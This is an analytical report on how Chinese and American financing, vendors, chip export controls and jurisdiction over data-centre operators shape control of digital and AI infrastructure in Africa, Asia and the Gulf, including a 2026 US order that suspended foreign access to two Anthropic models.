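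In September 2018 the newsletter *Africa Confidential* wrongly reported that the broadcaster ZNBC was "already Chinese-owned", confusing it with TopStar, the company that transmits the channels of ZNBC and other broadcasters. StarTimes owned most of TopStar, but ZNBC still belonged to the Zambian state (VOA, 2018).

The television venture still comes closer than Hambantota to giving China control of an asset through debt, but in a debt trap the lender gains control after the borrower defaults. StarTimes got its majority stake under the original agreement in May 2016, seven months before China Exim Bank signed the loan and more than four years before Zambia defaulted. AidData describes a similar venture in Burundi, in which the national broadcaster has 40 percent and the network becomes a public asset after 25 years.

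A majority owner of TopStar might be able to favour its own channels or hinder a critical one. None of the accounts of the venture describes StarTimes doing this on Beijing's behalf, so the case is evidence only of a capability, the lowest grade. The commercial advantage is easier to see, since StarTimes won a contract financed by a Chinese state bank and a market for its own pay-television service.

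Zambia had drawn $193 million of the loan by July 2022, little more than 1 percent of its public foreign debt and too little to threaten the country. But pledging all its income seriously reduced the broadcaster's independence. A country's total debt is therefore a poor guide to whether a loan gives the lender control over a particular institution.

### The Solomon Islands' phone towers

In August 2022 the Solomon Islands government announced that it would borrow about $66 million from China Exim Bank for Huawei to build 161 mobile phone towers. The 20-year loan carried 1 percent interest and equaled roughly 4 percent of the country's annual output.

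If the government repaid the loan in 15 equal payments after a grace period, each would be about $4.8 million. The government said the towers would earn enough to cover the loan. That may be optimistic, because many were meant for thinly populated islands that phone companies had avoided for commercial reasons. If the towers earned too little, taxpayers would have to make up the difference, but payments of this size are unlikely to bankrupt the country by themselves.

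The order of events also counts against the debt-trap claim. The Solomon Islands switched diplomatic recognition from Taiwan to China in 2019 and signed a security agreement with Beijing in April 2022. Both came before the loan, so China could not have used the debt to obtain them. The loan looks more like a benefit of the new relationship, or a way to strengthen it.

The loan could still make the relationship harder to leave. The contract is not public, so outsiders do not know whether it treats a break with China as a default, as the China Development Bank's contracts do. If it does, a future government that wanted to recognise Taiwan again would have to be ready to repay the whole loan at once.

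## The cost of changing supplier and the bargaining power of host governments

A government can repay its loan and still depend on the company that built its network. If changing supplier would cost more than it saves, the vendor can charge more than a competitor would. There is much less evidence that the vendor's government can turn that dependence into political concessions.

### How dependence builds up

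Chinese firms increasingly sell networks, data centres, applications and model rules for governing data as one bundle, which Thibaut calls a "Chinese tech stack". Each purchase makes another from the same vendor more attractive and a later switch harder, an effect Thibaut calls cumulative lock-in. If a government buys its network from Huawei, its engineers learn Huawei's software and will find a Huawei data centre easier to run than a rival's. Once the ministries' records are in that data centre, officials will tend to buy applications that already work with it, and they may prefer to deal with one company instead of several. To change the data centre's supplier later, the government would have to make the new supplier's equipment work with everything else it has bought.

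This account is plausible, but Thibaut doesn't measure how much each extra layer adds to the cost of leaving. *Woven Networks* (El Kadi, 2025), a doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, provides more detailed evidence on Huawei and ZTE in Algeria and Egypt, drawing on 107 interviews with officials, engineers and managers. Training by the two companies gave local staff useful skills, but it also made them more familiar with Chinese products than with any others.

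The software adds to the dependence on the supplier. Huawei, like many vendors, says its cloud platform is compatible with OpenStack, a free system for running clouds. But vendors add their own features, with different data formats and login methods, and a customer that uses those features can't simply copy its files and programs to another company's cloud. One engineer at a Chinese firm told El Kadi that a modern cloud is "designed so the manufacturer stays involved" in running it, and that this was true of the whole industry. El Kadi finds that Amazon, Microsoft and Google lock in their customers in much the same way.

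### What it costs to leave

The cost of changing supplier has four main parts. The amounts below are invented and assume a medium-sized government system that will be used for another ten years.

| Part of the switching cost | Illustrative amount | What the host pays for |
|---|---|---|
| New equipment | $35 million | Replacing hardware that still works |
| Moving data | $10 million | Converting records and applications so that the new system can use them |
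| Retraining | $5 million | Teaching staff the new system, and hiring help while they learn |
| Downtime | $10 million | Lost service, and running both systems until the new one is reliable |
| Total | $60 million | |

If a rival offers equally good service, the most that the existing vendor can add to the rival's price is roughly:

extra charge per year = switching cost / years of use = $60 million / 10 = $6 million

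If the vendor charges $5 million a year extra, leaving would save the host $50 million over ten years but cost $60 million, so the host stays. At $7 million a year, it would do better to leave. These figures ignore interest. A host that borrows at 5 percent to pay for the change would need to save about $7.8 million a year to break even, so the vendor could charge up to that much extra before the host would gain by leaving.

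The vendor's advantage shrinks as the equipment ages. When the hardware wears out, the host has to buy new equipment whether or not it changes supplier, so the $35 million is no longer a cost of switching. The remaining switching cost is $25 million, or $2.5 million a year over the life of the next system. A government can therefore bargain best when the old system is due for replacement, if it starts looking for other suppliers early enough.

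Lock-in can also lower the original price. A vendor that expects to earn an extra $6 million a year later can bid less now, and competition may lead vendors to pass much of that future profit on to the buyer. Thibaut reports that Chinese cloud services in Southeast Asia commonly cost 20 to 40 percent less than American ones, though state support and price wars inside China may explain the discount just as well. A tied loan reduces the buyer's gain from competition because it limits which vendors can bid for the first contract.

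The example's figure of $60 million is about right for a small phone company, but replacing equipment in a national network can cost far more. In 2020 the US Congress set aside $1.9 billion to reimburse phone companies, mainly small and rural ones, for replacing equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. By 2022 the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecom regulator, had put the cost at $4.98 billion for 126 approved applications, or about $40 million each. Congress did not agree to cover the remaining $3.08 billion until December 2024. In 2020 the British government estimated that its restrictions on Huawei would cost up to £2 billion and delay the country's 5G networks by two to three years.

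Both governments made companies remove equipment that still worked, which is the expensive way to change supplier. A poor country might pay less for labour, but it would have more trouble raising the money. The Solomon Islands borrowed about $66 million for its Huawei towers. If it switched supplier soon after building them, it might have to borrow a similar amount again while still repaying the first loan.

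### When dependence becomes political leverage

A vendor that overcharges by $6 million a year is exploiting its position only to make money. The exporting country has political leverage only if it can stop the service, the host believes that it would, and it demands something the host would otherwise refuse.

The switching cost also limits the concessions such a threat can win. A government that could replace its vendor for $60 million has little reason to make a concession that would cost it $200 million, unless the replacement would take too long. The time needed to switch often matters more than the money. A mobile network can usually run for months without updates, which gives the host a chance to find other engineers, but a foreign company can switch off a cloud or satellite service the same day. Carrying out the threat also hurts the exporter, because the vendor loses a customer and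 alarms all its others.

The case that comes closest to meeting all these conditions involves the United States. In February 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that US negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Ukraine's access to Starlink, which its army relied on at the front, if Kyiv did not agree to a minerals deal. Ukraine had just rejected the first American proposal. It signed an agreement that April on better terms than those first offered, but Washington had also suspended military aid and intelligence sharing in the meantime, so nobody can say how much Starlink contributed to the result. The case falls just short of the middle grade of evidence because the sources are anonymous and Elon Musk, whose company runs Starlink, called the report false.

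In the Chinese cases, from Uganda's police unit to Zambia's television network, no vendor is reported to have threatened to withhold its services unless the government gave something up. The bank that threatened Argentina's railway loan was using credit as leverage, not digital infrastructure. Chinese officials have also reportedly used trade as leverage to sell networks, rather than networks as leverage for something else. In 2019 a leaked recording suggested that China's ambassador had told leaders of the Faroe Islands, which export a lot of salmon, that they would get a trade agreement only if Huawei got their 5G contract. China denied this.

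An exporter can gain influence without threatening anyone. The study linking Chinese commercial finance to votes at the United Nations found an especially strong association among democracies. Thibaut's explanation is that elected leaders can take credit for big, visible projects and so have a reason to stay on good terms with Beijing. If that is right, China benefits from goodwill, which a host with other lenders can withdraw more easily than it can replace a network.

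### Senegal's data centre

Many governments try to reduce their dependence through data localisation. In June 2021 President Macky Sall of Senegal ordered his government to move all its data and digital platforms, including those on foreign servers, to a new national data centre at Diamniadio, near Dakar. Huawei built the centre with a loan from China Exim Bank. The head of the state digital services agency said it would "definitively resolve" the question of Senegal's digital sovereignty.

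Sources disagree about the data centre's cost. Mandira Bagwandeen, a political scientist at Stellenbosch University who contributed to the same 2025 forum as Jili, puts it at $18.2 million, while El Kadi cites a loan of 46 billion CFA francs, or about $78 million. Exchange rates can't explain a gap this large, but the larger figure may cover more than the data centre.

Moving the records to Senegal puts them within reach of Senegalese courts and police, and makes it harder for a foreign government to seize or disconnect the servers. Officials can also still reach their files if an undersea cable breaks. But an engineer with an administrator's password can read a file stored in Diamniadio as easily as one stored in Paris. How much control Senegal has gained therefore depends on who administers the system, which the president's order doesn't settle.

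### Who runs the servers in Algeria and Egypt

El Kadi's two cases are a better test because both organisations had stored their data at home and run their own servers before turning to Huawei.

Sonatrach, Algeria's state oil and gas company, began bringing its data back from Europe and the United States in the early 2010s. It built five data centres to serve ten main departments and 200 subsidiaries. A full centre couldn't pass data to another automatically, and staff sometimes moved information between departments in Excel spreadsheets. Huawei blamed these problems partly on the mix of equipment from different vendors. It had an obvious interest in saying so, but El Kadi's interviews confirm that the system was cumbersome.

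Sonatrach then gave up on running its own system and chose Huawei, largely because of Huawei's prices and reputation. Under a three-stage plan, Huawei would put all the servers under one cloud platform, add software for managing Sonatrach's operations, and later install sensors and AI tools in the oil fields. Each stage makes Huawei harder to replace, because sensors often work only with their maker's data platform.

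Egypt's National Research Centre, a public body with about 4,800 scientists, had 11 engineers to look after servers in 16 buildings. It paid more than most public research organisations, but multinational companies kept hiring its engineers away. In 2017 it signed an agreement with Huawei for a single new data centre. Huawei promised that the system would need less skilled staff, which solved an immediate problem but also reduced the research centre's ability to manage without Huawei later.

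Several Egyptian engineers at Huawei told El Kadi that the company kept continuous access to data in the systems it ran. A recent recruit in Cairo described taking data from customers' servers, cleaning it and looking for patterns. The recruit said Huawei gave the results to the customers, so this was a service to them. El Kadi found no evidence that Huawei exploited either organisation's data for itself. The interviews are good evidence that Huawei had access, but they show only that it was capable of spying, which is the lowest grade of evidence that it did.

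El Kadi's conclusion that control over the infrastructure and its data remains "firmly in the hands" of Huawei seems too strong. Both organisations own their data centres, and the Egyptian one kept some of its own technical staff. They could presumably order Huawei's engineers out, though they would then struggle to keep the infrastructure running. Local storage has given them legal authority over their data and physical possession of it, but not the ability to operate the system alone. A host that wants that ability has to employ enough administrators, supervise the vendor's access and insist on data formats that other companies can read. It will find these terms easier to get before signing the contract than afterwards.

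Localisation does less for citizens. Egypt's 2020 data protection law exempts the security agencies, and by October 2024 Algeria had still not created the authority meant to enforce its 2018 law. In both countries, keeping data inside the country has made it easier for the state to watch people.

### What host governments choose

The two organisations asked Huawei to take over, and neither China nor Huawei forced these arrangements on anyone. Egypt had political reasons to welcome the company. After the 2013 coup, the United States suspended military aid to Egypt, and President Abdel Fattah al-Sisi moved closer to China and Russia. On a visit to Beijing in 2015, he met Huawei's chairwoman and asked the company to do more in Egypt. Using a Chinese supplier can make a government less dependent on Washington while making it newly dependent on the supplier.

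Hosts also benefit. El Kadi compared 132 countries between 2008 and 2022 and estimated that joining the Belt and Road raised the share of people online by 2.8 percentage points. In a country of 50 million people, that would mean 1.4 million more internet users. The estimate covers the whole programme, so it doesn't isolate the effect of Huawei or ZTE.

Some of the dependence comes from the host governments' own rules. Algeria licenses local cloud companies for at most seven years, and providers told El Kadi that officials sometimes withdrew licences without explanation to make room for people with better connections. Customers are reluctant to trust their records to a company that could lose its licence. Egyptian firms with experience of building data centres complain that public tenders set requirements only large foreign firms can meet, while officials say the local firms lack drive. In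 either country, changing the rules for licences or tenders might widen the choice of suppliers more cheaply than building another data centre.

Malaysia has kept a wider choice of suppliers. In 2021 a state company chose Ericsson to build one 5G network for all the country's phone companies to share. The government later decided to allow a second network, despite American and European warnings about Chinese vendors. The phone company U Mobile won the right to build it in 2024 and chose Huawei and ZTE. Amazon and Microsoft run cloud regions in Malaysia, and Thibaut notes that Alibaba and Huawei are expanding there too. If one vendor raised its prices or withdrew its engineers, Malaysia would still have a network built by another.

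A second network costs money because it duplicates some equipment. Sonatrach's experience also suggests that mixing vendors within one system can cause trouble if nobody makes the parts work together. Malaysia can afford a second network more easily than a small, poor country could. India has gone further by reserving some work for its own companies. In 2024 its central bank invited only local firms to bid to build a cloud for financial institutions. El Kadi doubts that smaller countries have enough customers to support a domestic industry and suggests that they cooperate regionally.

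A host can also renegotiate or refuse. Zimbabwe asked CloudWalk for a discount once it realised how valuable its citizens' facial data was, and Hikvision's competing offer presumably made that easier. Zambia cancelled the undisbursed portions of 14 Chinese loans. Both governments were poor, and one was bankrupt, so bargaining power doesn't depend entirely on wealth. But cancelling a project that has barely started is much easier than replacing a system that ministries already use every day.

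### Microsoft and G42 in Kenya

In 2024 Microsoft and G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi, announced a $1 billion data centre at Olkaria in Kenya. It would have run on geothermal power and housed a new Microsoft cloud region for East Africa. According to *China's Digital Silk Road tightens grip on Africa* (Akwagyiram, 2026), President William Ruto confirmed in May 2026 that the project would not go ahead.

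The developers planned to start with 100 megawatts of power and expand to 1,000. Kenya produces about 3,000 megawatts and uses about 2,400 at peak times. Sandy Okoth, an official at Kenya's investment agency, said the project would have taken more than half the country's power, according to allAfrica's *Africa's AI Future Hinges On Smaller, Local Data Centres* (2026). On his own figures, it would have taken about a third. The full project would still have needed more than the 600 megawatts Kenya has to spare at peak times, though the first phase would have needed much less.

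Okoth said the main obstacle was who would bear the risk. G42 reportedly wanted the government to guarantee the full expansion, which would have left taxpayers liable if a private investment failed. Kenya declined and offered reforms instead, including cheaper electricity at off-peak hours and the right to buy power directly from private producers. This is the Kenyan account, and G42 might describe its request differently.

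The guarantee G42 wanted would have exposed Kenya to a risk similar to the one it accepted when it borrowed from a Chinese state bank for the data centre at Konza. The government owes that money whether or not the project succeeds, although Akwagyiram writes that Chinese credit shifts risk from African treasuries to Chinese lenders. The loan did spare the treasury the initial cost, and it left a Kenyan state agency as the owner of the building, whereas G42 and its partners would have owned the data centre at Olkaria.

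By refusing, Kenya also gave up a project whose first phase alone would have more than quadrupled East Africa's data-centre capacity. All the region's data centres together draw only about 30 megawatts, according to a 2025 industry estimate. In May 2026, renting one of Nvidia's H100 chips, which companies use to train and run AI models, cost $13.55 an hour in Africa, 85 percent more than the world average, partly because supply was scarce. Kenya was able to say no to an American company and its Gulf partner, but it had no other offer of the same size.

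### American money for African networks

American financing has since become easier to get. On 11 September 2026 Africell, the only American-owned mobile operator in Africa, announced a loan of nearly $100 million from the US Export-Import Bank. Africell has 15 million customers in four countries. *Trump administration to lend $100 million to telecoms firm Africell* (Alper, 2026) describes the loan as part of a campaign against Huawei, which has about 52 percent of the African market for 5G infrastructure. Africell will spend the money on American and European technology for its business in Angola, according to *Trump administration lends $100M to US-owned cell phone network in Africa* (ABC News, 2026). Chinese tied loans carry a similar restriction, but this loan can also be spent on equipment from allied suppliers, which Africell needs because American firms mostly sell only parts of a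 mobile network.

Five days later the US International Development Finance Corporation (DFC), a government agency that invests in developing countries, said it would invest up to $155 million in WIOCC, a company with cables, fibre networks and data centres in more than 30 African countries. The agency said the investment supports American "hyperscalers", the largest cloud companies (Miriri, 2026, *US agency to invest $155 million in African digital infrastructure firm WIOCC*). But WIOCC rents capacity to any phone or internet company, so the investment doesn't by itself commit a host country to American services.

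Huang Meibo and Niu Dongfang (2026), two scholars at a Shanghai university, see the WIOCC deal as part of a wider American strategy. They argue in the Chinese business outlet Yicai that whoever helps build cables and data centres will find it easier to sell cloud services, computing power and software later. Thibaut makes much the same argument about China. Huang and Niu recommend that China respond by buying more shares in African companies and relying less on loans for individual projects.

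The Africell and WIOCC deals are together worth up to about $255 million. Chinese loans for African digital projects averaged $435 million a year between 2015 and 2018, and the policy banks have cut their overseas lending sharply since then. American support is therefore no longer trivial by comparison, although both deals came in a single week in September and their total is not an annual average. A US government study cited by Thibaut found that China provided $679 billion across five infrastructure sectors through the Belt and Road between 2013 and 2021, about nine times the American total of $76 billion.

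The DFC now has more money to offer. In November 2026 one of its executives said it had committed more than $14.5 billion in Africa and that Congress had raised its worldwide limit from $60 billion to $205 billion (allAfrica, 2026). Both figures cover projects from mines to hospitals, so they don't show how much will go to digital networks.

African and Gulf investors are another alternative. The Africa Finance Corporation, a development lender owned mainly by African institutions, and the Saudi company Vision Invest agreed to put $300 million into WIOCC, nearly twice the American contribution. Some of the new investment may only replace old money. Telecompaper's *WIOCC Group secures backing from AFC, Vision Invest and US DFC* reports that an earlier investor will sell its entire stake once the deal is complete.

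In November Mondli Gungubele, South Africa's deputy communications minister, told a technology conference in Cape Town that "adoption is not the same as ownership" and complained that much of the value of African users' data still leaves the continent (Tredger, 2026, *Africa urged to cement digital sovereignty*). South Africa has more than 50 data centres and a choice of foreign and African companies to run them. Most African countries have far fewer data centres. Rwanda, for example, has three.

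The new American money also goes mostly to companies, whereas Chinese policy banks have usually lent to governments. A phone company in Angola can now get American credit for Nokia equipment. A ministry that wants its own data centre and 20 years to pay for it has gained much less from the September deals, and its only complete offer may still come from China.

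## Chips and cloud services: control by licence and by jurisdiction

A government that wants to run AI in its own country needs a data centre, a loan to pay for it, and specialised chips. American companies design most of these chips, which gives the US government more control over AI infrastructure abroad than it has ever had over foreign phone networks.

### Four points of control

American law can apply to each step companies have to take before anyone in a host country can use a leading AI model: selling the chips, renting out time on them, running the data centre and opening the model to customers.

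| Point of control | Who decides | How a breach comes to light | How the host could escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sale | The US Commerce Department, through export licences | Sellers' records, customs checks and tip-offs | Buy through an intermediary, or buy chips made without American technology |
| Conditions on who uses the chips | The Commerce Department, but sellers and data centres have to check the customers | Ownership checks and reports to Washington | Hide who the customer is, or use other chips |
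| Authority over the data centre's operator | The government of the country where the operator is based | The operator's own records | Hire a local operator |
| Access to the model | The developer, unless its government intervenes | Account and usage records | Run an open-weight model on local machines |

Most of Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, but American export law also covers foreign-made goods if their makers used certain American technology or software. The licence requirement therefore applies almost everywhere the chips go.

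A licence can also restrict what happens after the sale. In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming it would deny licences to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China, and began judging applications case by case. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), exporters must certify, among other things, that America has enough of the chips, that an independent American tester has examined the chips for export, and that safeguards cover the buyer's customers and remote users.

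These controls depend on companies understanding the rules, which have changed often. Since November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips go to a subsidiary elsewhere. In January 2025 the Biden administration added the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that put countries into tiers. In May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the new rule, and some companies may have concluded that the older requirement had lapsed too. Quartz (2026) reports that Chinese companies may have used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to buy Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips without licences.

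On 31 May 2026 the department issued guidance that the 2023 requirement was still in force, according to Greenberg Traurig (2026), another law firm. But the guidance let "bona fide" data-centre operators keep using the chips they had. Holland & Knight (2026) points out that the guidance did not define "bona fide", so a company that had bought chips during the confusion might have been able to keep running them.

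### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't import an Nvidia chip could legally rent the same chip in another country. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a 2009 official opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, that selling computing power over the internet is not an export.

Under a new rule that took effect on 19 November, sellers need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule (BIS, 2026).

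The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, this gives:

989 × 16 = about 15,800 per chip

12,000,000 / 15,800 = about 760 chips

Newer chips have higher scores, so it takes fewer of them to reach the limit. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in 2024, on 2,048 chips with the same score as the H100, which together come to about 2.7 times the limit. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough computing power abroad to run a modest service, but not enough to train a leading model in the usual time.

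Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how the rule is meant to prevent evasion. An operator can't split a Chinese customer's work between several linked data centres to stay below the threshold, because the threshold applies to all of them together. The rule also covers chips that an operator bought for another purpose and later switched to Chinese customers. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat matters because data centres have to keep buying new chips to stay competitive.

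Sellers now also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk that buyers will pass them on. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies based in the United States are exempt if monthly reports are filed. This gives American cloud companies an advantage in those countries. Microsoft, for example, can install the chips in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian firm has to wait for its supplier to get one.

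The US government can't see who logs in to a server in Malaysia, so enforcement depends largely on the companies. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the rule requires data centres and exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on customers, including who owns them. Shell companies can make this difficult. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, of passing Nvidia chips to China. Johnson cites reports that Megaspeed made $12 billion in deals with Nvidia, which suggests that even a very large buyer may not come under suspicion until after the chips have been delivered.

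Host governments have their own reason to help, as Stan reports that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or new licence requirements. Malaysia planned to alert its data centres to companies on American blacklists, according to a headline in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The newspaper also mentions a *New York Times* report that a company called Speedmatrix had operated Nvidia chips for the Chinese technology company Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia.

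### The effect on Chinese developers

Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, is especially exposed to the rule. *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company rents its computing power for training and gives priority to overseas providers. According to people familiar with the matter cited in the Business Times story, Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses its overseas access entirely.

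Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November but missed the date. One source blamed this partly on American companies' growing success in preventing distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). The source said the chip rule could delay the release until early 2027 or later.

The November rule is a documented act, the middle grade of evidence, but its effect is still a forecast. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* appeared a week after the rule took effect and relied on anonymous sources. It also describes the chip rule and the campaign against distillation as simultaneous pressures, which will make their effects hard to separate. A delay to one model may not mean that a company has stopped improving. That same week, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a smaller model that it says matches much larger ones.

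The rule may affect the host countries sooner. The Business Times page links to a story about Asian data centres approaching American customers to replace Chinese ones. The price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. Lost Chinese demand could explain the fall, but so could an increase in supply. The data centres' search for American customers suggests that the rule gives Washington some control over whom they serve, even though the rule mainly targets China.

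### Who runs 775 data centres

Export controls work best before a chip is delivered. Once it is installed, the exporting country may have more power over the company that runs the data centre than over the chip itself. A government can claim authority over its own companies wherever they operate, and the CLOUD Act already applies this principle to data.

Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, estimated how far this power might extend. They searched for data centres, supercomputers and computing clouds in 193 countries, excluding the United States. For each country, they put a standard question to Perplexity, an AI search tool, and checked the sources themselves. The search, which ended in the third quarter of 2024, found 775 existing and planned projects worth a total of $360 billion in 123 countries.

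A company counted as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services there, but not if it supplied only equipment or money. Chip counts are public for few projects, so the researchers used investment as a rough measure of computing capacity.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
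| Chinese, including projects in China | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Chinese, outside China only | 6% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Host country's own (except China) | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies ran fewer than a fifth of the projects, but these were generally the expensive ones. The researchers combined their result with an estimate that 54 percent of the world's data-centre capacity is inside the United States:

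0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) = 0.76

On this estimate, the US government could claim legal authority over about 76 percent of the world's computing capacity, because the data centres are in the United States or run by American companies.

The figure could be too high or too low. It counts every project without a known operator as non-American. American companies account for about 75 percent of the investment in projects with a known operator, and applying that share to the unknown projects would raise the total to about 89 percent. But China publishes little about its data centres, so the dataset probably leaves out a lot of capacity beyond American reach. The standard question also asked about partnerships with large companies, which may have turned up too many American projects. The data also predate the most recent wave of construction.

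Richardson and colleagues also write that foreign companies operate about 53 percent of the investment. That figure seems to include Chinese companies operating in China. Counting only Chinese companies' projects abroad reduces the foreign share to about 49 percent.

They suggest that authority over operators may be Washington's second most far-reaching means of influencing AI abroad, after export controls on chips. Export controls come first because they reach almost everyone. Every AI project in the dataset that disclosed its processors used American designs, including projects run by local companies. But export controls may weaken as other countries develop substitutes, while authority over operators would still cover equipment already in place. For example, Washington could require an American operator to keep records of large training runs or refuse service to a particular customer.

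This ranking compares how many data centres each power could reach, not how well either works. As Richardson and colleagues acknowledge, a legal claim isn't the same as control. The host government can send police to the building or cut off its electricity, and two governments may give the company contradictory orders. The study is therefore evidence of a capability, the lowest grade.

A host can escape this control by hiring a local operator, if it can find a capable one and is willing to pay to switch. Many companies instead offer "sovereign" clouds, which promise local control over foreign technology. Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026), in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, compare these with the concessions that gave foreign companies exclusive rights to Middle Eastern oil in the twentieth century. They accept that the comparison is imperfect, because the oil companies came for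 something the host already had, while AI companies bring the technology with them. This difference probably leaves the host weaker, because the chips in a nationalised data centre would soon need replacing, whereas a country that nationalises an oil field still has the oil.

### The American AI Exports Program

The United States has also tried to spread its technology. The July 2025 executive order on complete AI packages told the Commerce Department to run the American AI Exports Program. Companies apply in groups and name the countries they want to supply. A package combines chips and data-centre equipment, tools for preparing data, AI models, security measures and applications for fields such as farming or healthcare. The department chooses which packages to support after consulting other agencies, and the government can then help with diplomacy, loans and guarantees. The order did not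 exempt the packages from export controls, so a host country would still depend on American licences.

The department asked industry for comments on the programme in October 2025. By the following June, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) were arguing in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the government should use the programme as an instrument of foreign policy, not just approve deals that companies would have made anyway. No contract signed under the programme appears to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether the government has attached conditions beyond those in an ordinary licence. If Winter-Levy and Tawil are right, the programme has so far added little to Washington's control.

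### The campus in Abu Dhabi

An agreement with the United Arab Emirates shows more clearly what each side can get. In May 2025, two months before the order, the two governments announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi designed for 5 gigawatts of power. G42, the local AI company that later failed to agree terms in Kenya, would build it. The first part, Stargate UAE, was to have 1 gigawatt, and the partners planned to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026. Two American companies would operate it: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and the cloud company Oracle.

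The Emirates gained a site for some of the world's largest computing clusters and a better chance of getting chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements.

The United States gained chip sales and American operators for much of the campus. The Emirates also promised to align its security rules with American ones and to invest in data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the Emirates. Washington therefore has power over both the supply of chips and the companies running many of them. The Emirates depends on the United States, but it has some bargaining power because American companies want its land, electricity and money.

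G42, which used to work closely with Huawei and other Chinese suppliers, had already made a larger concession. In December 2023 its chief executive told the *Financial Times* that it was phasing out Chinese hardware because it couldn't work fully with both sides and keep its American partners. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in April 2024.

G42's decision comes closer to control than anything documented for Huawei, because a foreign company gave up a supplier to keep its access to American technology. G42's chief executive gave that as the reason, so the evidence is nearly as strong as a measured effect. But G42 was well paid for its choice and might have moved towards better American chips without political pressure.

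### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

Chip controls take months to affect a host, but access to a model can end within hours. On 9 June 2026 the American developer Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5. According to *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House two days later that users could get around the model's safeguards. Officials tried to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily.

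On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Cody (2026) explains in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* that the order covered even the company's foreign employees. Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationalities in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The department ended the controls on 30 June, as recorded in Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had added safeguards by then, and it began restoring Fable 5 on 1 July. Foreign customers had lost access for 19 days because of a decision their governments had no part in.

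The documented order is the best evidence that Washington can stop a foreign country from using an American model. It isn't an example of leverage over a host country, because Washington demanded nothing from any foreign government and the concession came from Anthropic.

The legal basis is controversial. Egan (2026), a former legal adviser at the State Department and National Security Council, calls the controls "unprecedented". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government used export law for a purpose it wasn't designed for and decided arbitrarily, with no agreed test for when a model is too dangerous. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationalities. If companies start checking, the government could cut off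 foreigners next time without inconveniencing Americans, which would make the power easier to use.

Cody argues that the controls were hard to sustain because customers could get comparable models elsewhere. That may have added to the pressure to lift them, but the government did so only after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards, so it may simply have got what it wanted.

The US government has continued to influence who gets new models. In June OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 to organisations the government had vetted. In early August the administration reportedly finished a framework for testing leading models but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes the framework as "voluntary" in name only. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that outsiders don't know which models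 the framework covers or whether it stops companies from sharing them with foreign governments. A ministry that builds its services on an American model therefore can't be sure it will get the next version.

It could avoid this risk by using an open-weight model. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. A government order can't remove copies already running on other people's machines, although the host still needs chips to run them.

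### What Huawei can offer

Huawei is the obvious alternative for a host that wants to avoid American chips, but as of 2025 it had few chips to sell abroad. That June the head of BIS told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year and that most or all would go to customers in China. He had an interest in showing that American controls were working, but Huawei's reported offers abroad were also small. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei had approached potential buyers in the Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand about orders in the low thousands of chips and had not completed a deal.

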